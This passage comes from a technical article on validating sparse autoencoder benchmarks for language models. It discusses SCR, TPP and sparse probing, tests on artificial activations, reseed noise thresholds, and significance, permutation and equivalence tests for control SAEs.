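One possible cause is the fixed number of removals. In the oracle, removing one or two latents should be enough to eliminate most spurious features. The evaluation removes ten, and the others may carry something the probe needs. Removing 500 takes out about one latent in eight, which may well include the latent for the wanted feature. A good SAE then loses that feature completely. A poor SAE may keep part of it in other latents or in the reconstruction error, which SCR adds back, and so score higher. Nobody has tested this explanation, but scoring the oracle with one or two latents removed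 would be an easy first test.

### Features the SAE had no room to learn

The negative-control tasks concern the 12,288 rarer features, which Chanin assumed the SAEs hadn't learned. Scores on these tasks shouldn't depend on how well an SAE has learned its own features, so their correlation with true quality should be near zero.

For sparse probing with 16 latents, the correlation with GT-MCC was +0.19 on single features and −0.22 on combinations, both consistent with zero. For TPP, the correlation was +0.42 with ten latents removed and +0.71 with 500. TPP therefore correlated more strongly with decoder quality on features the SAEs supposedly hadn't learned than on those they had. Chanin suspects TPP responds to latents that mix several features. SCR has no such control because it needs activations that contain both features of a pair, and rare features almost never occur together.

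The result of this control depends on how rare the excluded features are. When Chanin made all features 1.5 times as frequent, the correlation for sparse probing on single excluded features rose from +0.23 to +0.73 (both figures include the degraded SAEs and the oracle). He explains that a probe can detect a frequent feature through other features that tend to occur with it. An SAE without a latent for "harbour" may still have latents for "ship" and "sea", and a better SAE will represent those more cleanly. A correlation on excluded features is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that a benchmark is broken.

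### Why an encoder-only score can follow decoder quality

Sparse probing scores track GT-MCC across the 35 SAEs, even though sparse probing never uses the decoder and GT-MCC measures only the decoder. This is possible because all the SAEs are intact, so training has fitted each encoder to its decoder.

Sparse probing follows GT-MCC more closely than it follows GT-F1, which is stranger, since GT-F1 is the measure of the encoder. Chanin attributes this to surplus activity. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 activations, and its latent is strongly active on those 100 and weakly active on 100 others. The latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.5, so its F1 is

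$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

A probe can classify every case correctly by setting its cut-off above the weak activations, and the decoder vector may also be accurate. Raising L0 adds more of these surplus activations, which lowers GT-F1 in most designs but leaves GT-MCC unchanged or slightly higher. The panel covers seven levels of L0, so the two scores that surplus activations don't lower tend to agree. The correlation therefore depends partly on which SAEs are in the panel.

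### Scores during training

Chanin couldn't measure true quality on a real language model, so he assumed that an SAE gets better as it trains. He trained four SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Two used BatchTopK and two used a Matryoshka design, which trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself. One SAE of each design had an L0 of 50 and the other an L0 of 100.

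Sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp and RAVEL's disentanglement score rose during training in all four SAEs. In all four, TPP rose with ten latents removed but fell with 50 or more. With 500 removed, it fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. SCR also fell in all four with 50 or more removed. Even at its standard setting of ten, it fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.287 on SCR at that setting.

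Chanin writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. His slopes don't support that claim, because they leave out the first 100 million tokens. They do show that a partly trained SAE can outscore the finished one, which is still a serious fault in a score meant to guide development.

The assumption that training improves an SAE is also questionable. Training lowers a loss made up of reconstruction error and sparsity, but the latents could become less meaningful as the loss falls. A score that declines during training might then be correct. This is less plausible for SCR with 500 latents removed, which also produced the wrong order on the artificial activations.

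For TPP, the two tests conflict. On artificial activations, the score tracks GT-MCC only when the experimenters remove many latents, but on Gemma it rises with training only when they remove few. The score's upper limit may explain why it declines on Gemma when they remove many. Once the class's own probe has fallen to chance accuracy, removing more latents can damage only the other probes, which lowers the score. A better SAE would reach that point after fewer removals.

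### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most proposals for new SAEs are small changes to old ones, so a useful benchmark has to detect small differences. Chanin tested for this ability with four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting, the number of nested groups sampled at each step. He trained each version from three random seeds and evaluated it repeatedly during training.

He then split the variation in each score into three parts: differences between versions, between seeds, and between points in the same training run. If the score were pure noise, differences between versions would account for more than 20% of the variation less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of 34 metrics exceeded 20%. Four of them don't measure whether latents are meaningful: explained variance, squared error, the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction, and the share of latents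 that are ever active. The others were sae-probes with one latent (27%), sae-probes with five (25%), and RAVEL's disentanglement score (25%).

Nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, ranked a different version best for each of the three seeds. Choosing at random from four versions would produce this result three times in eight, or for about 13 of 34 metrics, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

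The four versions may also be equally good. Their reconstruction errors differed consistently, but nobody knows whether their latents did. If they didn't, a metric that showed no difference was correct. SAEs trained on artificial activations could settle this, because an experimenter could choose versions with slightly different GT-MCC and check which scores also differ.

The metrics agreed better on the four SAEs with different designs and L0, where the average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was +0.44, compared with +0.08 for the similar versions. Autointerp was one of the weaker metrics even on this easier set. The spread between its average scores for the four SAEs was only 1.8 times its fluctuation during training, and Chanin likens choosing a winner from one checkpoint at that level to a coin flip. His recommendation to report autointerp therefore has limited support. Its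 scores are repeatable and rise with training, but it hasn't been put through the ground-truth test.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Explained variance also rejects controls easily, as it did with every frozen baseline. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations to test whether high explained variance means that the SAE has found the true features.

The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In a version of the data where all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder vector.

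This result is possible because, with 32 features per dimension, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same activation. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activation well using the wrong set.

TopK SAEs, which keep exactly 20 latents active for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves training less room to find an alternative solution. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch.

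In the other version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Those percentages make the failure look worse than it is, because they count a feature that appears three times in a million activations as much as one that appears 60,000 times. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If the SAEs recovered roughly the most common features, TopK found nearly all the features usually present in an activation. The result with equally common features is stronger evidence, because the features missed there were no rarer than the rest.

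*SynthSAEBench* contains a similar case. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time subtracting what the last one explained. They had the highest explained variance of the five designs but scored poorly on GT-MCC and F1, the two measures of true quality. With the same features in fewer dimensions, their explained variance rose while GT-MCC and F1 fell, because they used the overlap between directions without learning the features.

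### From artificial activations to language models

The two sets of artificial activations differ in difficulty. When an SAE estimates the strength of one feature, the other active features add interference. If $k$ other features of similar strength have random directions in $n$ dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times the strength of one feature. This factor is 0.44 for Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 for *SynthSAEBench*. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setup, with correlated features, would only be harder. Correlations probably do make the task harder, but real models also have thousands of dimensions, which makes it easier.

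TopK's success may not extend to language models. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, because frozen versions of a TopK SAE did nearly as well as a fully trained one on Gemma. But they compared them on the same metrics that they argue can't establish whether an SAE has found the true features, so TopK could be recovering features in Gemma even though the scores are similar.

*SynthSAEBench* has better support as a model of real activations because it reproduces several findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally, and supervised probes beat SAEs (average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE). This support is slightly circular, because some of those findings come from SAEBench, and Chanin uses the artificial activations to judge SAEBench.

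Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the artificial data as a minimum test for SAE designs. Every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model, and one that passes may still not work there. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because the experimenter has to invent tasks as well as activations, and a benchmark could fail because the invented tasks don't resemble real ones. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, either.

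Chanin tested three variants of the artificial data, training five new SAEs on each. Across the variants, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which he says is more than noise can explain. That is too confident, because the correlation for five randomly ordered SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing's correlation varied just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00, and he attributes the zero to an irregular relation between L0 and GT-MCC in that variant. TPP improved, with correlations between +0.65 and +0.77, but these include the controls and the oracle, so part of the agreement comes from telling broken SAEs from perfect ones, which is easy.

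Even results on the same artificial data can disagree. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features better than the other four designs tested. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the benchmark's activations, Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different recovery measures and training settings, and TopK wasn't among the original five designs. A ranking of SAEs by true quality can therefore depend on choices unrelated to the language model.

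## How should the check be run, and how should its result be read?

A control that fairly tests one claim can be irrelevant to another, so a check should start by identifying the claim. Suppose a researcher builds a steering benchmark. A language model describes each latent from the passages that activate it, the researcher adds the latent's decoder vector to the activations, and a judge scores how well the resulting text fits the description. A good score should mean that the decoder vector pushes the model towards whatever the latent responds to.

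### The procedure

1. State the claim that a good score should support. Here, it is that each decoder vector belongs with its own latent.
2. Choose a control that destroys this and as little else as possible. A permuted decoder works because it gives each latent another latent's vector and leaves the encoder unchanged.
3. Match any other property that could affect the score. If the decoder vectors differ in length, rescale each one to the length of the vector it replaces, so that the control pushes equally hard.
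4. Draw the control several times, with a new random permutation each time.
5. Add a positive control. For steering, this could be a direction computed from labelled examples, such as the average activation on legal texts minus the average on other texts.
6. Compare the gap with the noise, having decided beforehand how large a gap would matter.
7. Report the gap on each metric separately, with its uncertainty.

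Other claims need other controls:

| Claim | Control that destroys it | What to match |
|---|---|---|
| Latents are active on the right tokens | Random encoder weights | Number of latents, L0 |
| Each decoder vector belongs with its latent | Permuted decoder | Vector lengths, reconstruction error |
| Training improved the decoder vectors | Frozen random decoder | Training data, L0 |
| The language model learned what the latents describe | SAE trained on a randomised model | Tokens, scale of the weights |
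| Two SAEs learned the same latents | Shuffled matches between them | Both SAEs |

Matching a control's density and reconstruction is difficult when the control needs training. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares SAEs trained on vision models and includes a control with a frozen random decoder. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the trained SAEs had 552 latents active per token and left 10.5% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen-decoder controls had 1,177 active latents and left 18.5% unexplained. If such a control scores lower, the cause could be its higher density or poorer reconstruction rather than its random directions.

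A single permutation may happen to score unusually high or low, so it is important to draw several controls. Chanin appears to have built each control once and scored it three times. If so, his figures for the controls include the noise in the evaluation but not the variation between permutations. A new permutation needs no training, so only the evaluation has to be rerun.

Some positive controls don't require knowledge of the true features. *Carrying Feature Ablations* copies each SAE, reorders the copy's latents, multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive factor, and divides its decoder vector by the same factor. Each latent still adds exactly what it added before, so a valid test should treat the copy as identical to the original. All 640 sampled latents passed the paper's test when paired with their rescaled copies, and none of 640 passed when the encoder weights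 were instead shuffled among the latents. The paper had set the required pass rates in advance, at least 95% for the rescaled copy and at most 5% for the shuffled one, and would have excluded any setting that missed them.

The rescaled copy would also be useful for SAE benchmarks. Sparse probing picks the latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes, so multiplying one latent's activations by 1,000 could change which latents it picks. Sparse probing scores are comparable only if every SAE follows the same scaling convention, such as decoder vectors of length 1.

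### Korznikov and colleagues' checklist

Korznikov and colleagues recommend a shorter protocol to anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines on the same data and with the same hyperparameters as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's vectors to follow the covariance of the activations, and draw the starting vectors of the other two baselines uniformly.
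2. Score the new SAE and all three baselines on the metrics that the argument relies on.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

Each of their training runs took about 12 hours on one GPU. Training the new SAE and its baselines with three seeds each would take 144 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for the new SAE alone.

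The checklist leaves out the positive control and a rule for judging whether a gap exceeds the noise. It should also include a check that the baselines trained properly, because the frozen decoder that collapsed on Llama used the covariance-based vectors that the checklist recommends. A new SAE would easily beat a collapsed baseline, so the gap would not be evidence of the SAE's quality.

### How large is the noise?

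Chanin measured reseed noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The table shows his results for a Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 65,000 latents. The last two columns give the smallest difference between two SAEs that exceeds the noise, first with one scoring run per SAE and then with three.

| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | One run each | Three runs each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
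| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
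| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.048 |

The threshold for single runs is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78, instead of the familiar 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. If two SAEs were equally good, their scores would differ by more than this threshold about 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that both SAEs are equally noisy.

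If each SAE has $S$ runs, Chanin's formula for comparing their averages is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

He writes that this comes to about $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the formula gives $2.27\,s$ and $1.46\,s$. The formula gives 1.6 only if 2.78 is replaced with 1.96, which treats the noise as known exactly. Using the printed figures would lead readers to accept as real some differences that noise could explain.

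On this SAE, one run isn't enough to distinguish TPP's standard score from zero. The score is 0.025, and the threshold for comparing it with a control is about 0.04.

The thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin writes that noise varies by up to about twofold across the four SAEs he tested, but his tables contain much larger differences. The standard deviation of TPP with ten latents removed is 0.003 on GPT-2 small and 0.015 on the smaller Gemma SAE. For SCR with 500 latents removed, the standard deviation ranges from 0.007 to 0.060. Researchers should therefore measure the noise on the SAEs they are comparing.

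Reseed noise is the right standard for judging a claim about one particular SAE. A claim about a design also has to allow for differences between training runs, which can be much larger. RAVEL's disentanglement score had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 when Chanin rescored the same SAE. The standard deviation was 0.049 across the three BatchTopK SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained for the same layer from different seeds. By the same method, two designs with one training run each would have to differ by about 0.3 for the gap to be good evidence of a difference between the designs.

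### Does TPP separate the permuted decoder?

A control can be much more or less noisy than the trained SAE. On SCR, for example, Chanin's permuted decoder had a standard deviation of 0.039 and his random projection 0.001. Welch's t-test allows for this by using each group's own standard deviation:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

On TPP, the trained SAE scored 0.046 ± 0.029 and the permuted decoder 0.004 ± 0.008, with three runs of each, so

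$$t = \frac{0.046 - 0.004}{\sqrt{(0.029^2 + 0.008^2)/3}} \approx \frac{0.042}{0.0174} \approx 2.4$$

With so few runs, a $t$ of 2.4 is weak evidence. Welch's test gives about 2.3 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.12, so two equally good SAEs would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.11. These runs don't establish Chanin's claim that the permuted decoder's score "crashes well outside reseed noise". The random projection gives almost the same result, with a $t$ of 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.12.

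SCR's separation is much clearer. The gap between 0.208 and −0.002 gives a $t$ of about 7.9 and a p-value of about 0.003.

Both calculations assume that the figures after ± are standard deviations. If they were standard errors, $t$ would be only 1.4 for TPP and 4.5 for SCR. The test also assumes independent runs and roughly bell-shaped noise, and three values are too few to check this.

TPP's separation may still be real. Chanin scored the same trained SAE five times in another part of the audit, getting a mean of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Substituting those runs gives a $t$ of about 4.1 and a p-value of about 0.007. But the two sets of runs may not be comparable, because their sae-probes scores differ by 0.075 for no stated reason. Running TPP several more times on both SAEs, in one configuration, would show whether the separation is real.

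### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume a bell curve. If the trained SAE and the control were equally good, the labels "trained" and "control" would be interchangeable, so the experimenter can reassign them in every possible way and recompute the gap each time. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

With three trained runs and three control runs, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, and only one puts the three highest scores in the trained group. However large the gap is, the smallest possible p-value from a permutation test is therefore 0.05 one-sided or 0.1 two-sided. SCR's much smaller p-value depends on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed. With five runs of each, there are 252 divisions, and the smallest possible p-values are about 0.004 one-sided and 0.008 two-sided.

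The same idea applies to repeated draws of the control. Suppose the experimenter draws $m$ permuted decoders and $b$ of them score at least as high as the intact SAE. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

The null hypothesis is that it doesn't matter which latent has which decoder vector. If that were true, the trained pairing would be equally likely to take any rank among the random permutations. If the trained pairing beats all of 19 permutations, the p-value is 0.05, and if it beats all of 99, the p-value is 0.01.

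A small p-value doesn't mean the gap is large. If an SAE beat each of 99 controls by 0.001, the evidence of a difference would be convincing, but the difference would be trivial.

It helps to score the trained SAE and the control with the same random seeds and test the differences between their scores. Both then get the same texts, so luck in the choice of texts largely cancels out. On an encoder-only benchmark with no other source of randomness, the trained SAE and a permuted-decoder control would score exactly the same on every seed, so a single pair of runs would show that the benchmark doesn't use the decoder.

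### When the gap is not significant

To claim that the control and the trained SAE are equally good, a researcher needs an equivalence test. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough, because it may only mean that there were too few runs, as with TPP.

The researcher first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The test then reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the two SAEs differ by at least $\delta$ and looks for evidence against it. In practice, the researcher computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and declares the two equivalent if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. (The level is 90% because this combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.)

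Chanin's sparse probing scores pass this test when the margin is set at 0.02, about a sixth of the gap between the trained SAE and the random projection. The trained SAE scored 0.858 ± 0.004 and the permuted decoder 0.857 ± 0.005, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.007 to 0.009. Equivalence is expected here because the benchmark never uses the decoder.

The best-known tie between a trained SAE and a baseline does not pass an equivalence check with a margin of 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues report causal editing scores of 0.720 ± 0.049 for the trained SAE and 0.728 ± 0.038 for the soft-frozen decoder. The averages are almost equal, but the 90% interval for the trained SAE's advantage runs from about −0.09 to 0.07. The trained SAE could be 0.07 better, which is about a third of its lead over an edit that does nothing. Three seeds are too few to establish equivalence at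 this margin. If the two SAEs were equal, about 14 seeds of each would give an 80% chance of showing it.

A significance test is appropriate when the control scores clearly lower, and an equivalence test when it seems to score the same. If neither test gives a clear answer, the right conclusion is that the experiment was too small.

### Controls for matching scores

Some evaluations compare two SAEs with each other. Researchers who train an SAE twice from different seeds often get different latents, which makes it hard to know which of them reflect the language model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent an SAE's features are across training runs. A common score finds the closest match for each decoder vector in the other SAE and averages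 the cosines. For decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of length 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j\; d_i \cdot d'_j$$

Two sets of random vectors score above zero on this measure because it takes the highest cosine among many candidates. With 16,384 random latents, that maximum is about four standard deviations above the mean, or roughly $4/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. This is 0.08 in 2,304 dimensions but 0.35 in 128, so a raw similarity of 0.35 could be strong evidence in a 2,304-dimensional model but no evidence in a 128-dimensional one.

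In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives this floor mathematically, and the predictions came within 0.03% of the similarity measured between random dictionaries. Liu also trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the floor. Stopping when reconstruction levelled off would have produced latents that reconstructed well but that another seed wouldn't reproduce.

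Multiples of the floor can mislead when the floors differ. A score of 0.73 at 2.44 times the floor implies a floor of about 0.30, so even two identical SAEs would reach only 3.3 times the floor. Liu reports a higher multiple for Pythia-410M, 4.3 to 4.7, but the actual similarity works out to about 0.5, lower than in the small transformer. The multiple is higher because Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 dimensions, where the floor for a few thousand latents is only about 0.11. Reporting both the raw score and the floor avoids this confusion.

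*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (also titled *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) computes a separate random floor for each similarity measure. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs make ten pairs, and each SAE is in four of them, so one unusual SAE can shift four of the ten scores. A test that treated the ten pairs as independent would underestimate the uncertainty.

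Two SAEs can also be more similar than random vectors because of something their training runs share. Liu found that restarting inactive latents raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of ordinary training. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a clearer example. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder vector as a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations, and earlier work had reported that they were unusually stable across seeds. But every run started from the same cluster centres, so the decoders agreed perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random starts, the average cosine distance between two archetypal SAEs was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The right control here is a pair of untrained SAEs with the same starting rule, which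 would have had a similarity of 1.

The experimenters also found that the average activation can inflate cosines. If every activation contains the same large offset, the cluster centres all point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. A control made of uniformly random vectors has no such offset, so it would set the floor too low.

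Shuffling the matches between two trained SAEs avoids many of these problems, because the vectors, the offset and the training all stay the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations* removes a latent from one SAE and its match from another, and compares the resulting changes in the vision model's output. A pair passes if the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. If the pairs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true pass rate would be about 0.07% (three divided by the number of pairs).

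But the pairs aren't independent. Each of the three settings has 512 pairs involving only 128 sampled latents, and the experimenter shuffled those pairs three times. Counting each latent once per setting leaves 384 trials and raises the limit to about 0.8%. That is still far below the 11% to 70% pass rates for correctly matched pairs, so the conclusion holds.

The paper also fixed a required gap in advance for its random-decoder control. Matched pairs had to pass at least ten percentage points more often than control pairs, none of which passed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 11.9% of matched pairs passed, but the confidence interval runs from 9.6% to 14.2%, so the true gap could be slightly too small. (The experimenter added the shuffled matches only after seeing the first results.)

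A control is also useful when the measure is unfamiliar. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes each latent by three variables from patient records and reports that 77% of matched latents share at least two of them across seeds. The paper also gives the rate for random pairs, 1.2%, without which few readers could judge the 77% figure.

### Four explanations for a control that passes

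If an equivalence test confirms that a control scores about as well as the trained SAE, there are four possible explanations, and each leads to a different follow-up experiment.

| Explanation | Follow-up experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark can't detect what the control destroyed | Remove that part of the SAE completely | The score stays the same |
| The benchmark measures the data | Change the task so that surface clues don't help | The control's score falls and the trained SAE's doesn't |
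| The control kept the content that matters | Destroy the learned content that remains | The control's score falls on the original task |
| The trained SAE really is no better | Run a method known to work | It scores well above both SAEs |

The easiest of these experiments is to remove a part completely. If a permuted decoder passes, the experimenter can set every decoder vector to zero and score the SAE again. The sparse probing score would stay the same, so sparse probing can't detect damage to the decoder. Under the other three explanations, the benchmark depends on the decoder, so zeroing it should lower the score.

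A benchmark measures the data when the texts or the activations already contain the answer in a form that almost any set of latents would preserve. Heap and colleagues raised this possibility for random transformers in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), the first version of their study. To test for it, the experimenter keeps both SAEs and changes the task. For example, the texts could all contain the word "bank", half meaning a riverbank and half a financial institution, with no other single word giving the meaning away. A latent tied to the word itself would be useless. If the control falls to chance and the trained SAE still does well, the original task could be solved with information that the SAE didn't need to learn. The random models' SAEs failed at a task of this kind, reconstructing the board in chess and Othello.

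An experimenter can test whether a control kept learned content by destroying more of that content in steps. For example, fully freezing the soft-frozen decoder clearly lowered its causal editing score. This isn't conclusive, because full freezing also worsened reconstruction, which can lower the score by itself. A better experiment would compare frozen and soft-frozen SAEs with the same explained variance, for instance by giving the frozen one more active latents.

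The conclusion that the trained SAE is no better needs the most support, because the experimenter must first rule out the other three. It also needs a positive control, to show that a better method could have scored higher on the benchmark. For example, in causal editing at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2b, even the trained SAEs scored about the same as an edit that does nothing. If a supervised method scored 0.8 at that layer, the information would be there to edit and the SAEs would have failed to isolate it. If the supervised method also scored 0.5, the experimenter could conclude nothing about the SAEs from the result.

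Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 Small comes closer to meeting this standard. SAEs trained on web text only tied with SAEs with frozen decoders, but SAEs fully trained on the test sentences beat the frozen ones, so the test could detect a better SAE. The tie still doesn't show that training the decoder on web text is useless, because the frozen SAEs had the advantage of being trained on the test sentences.
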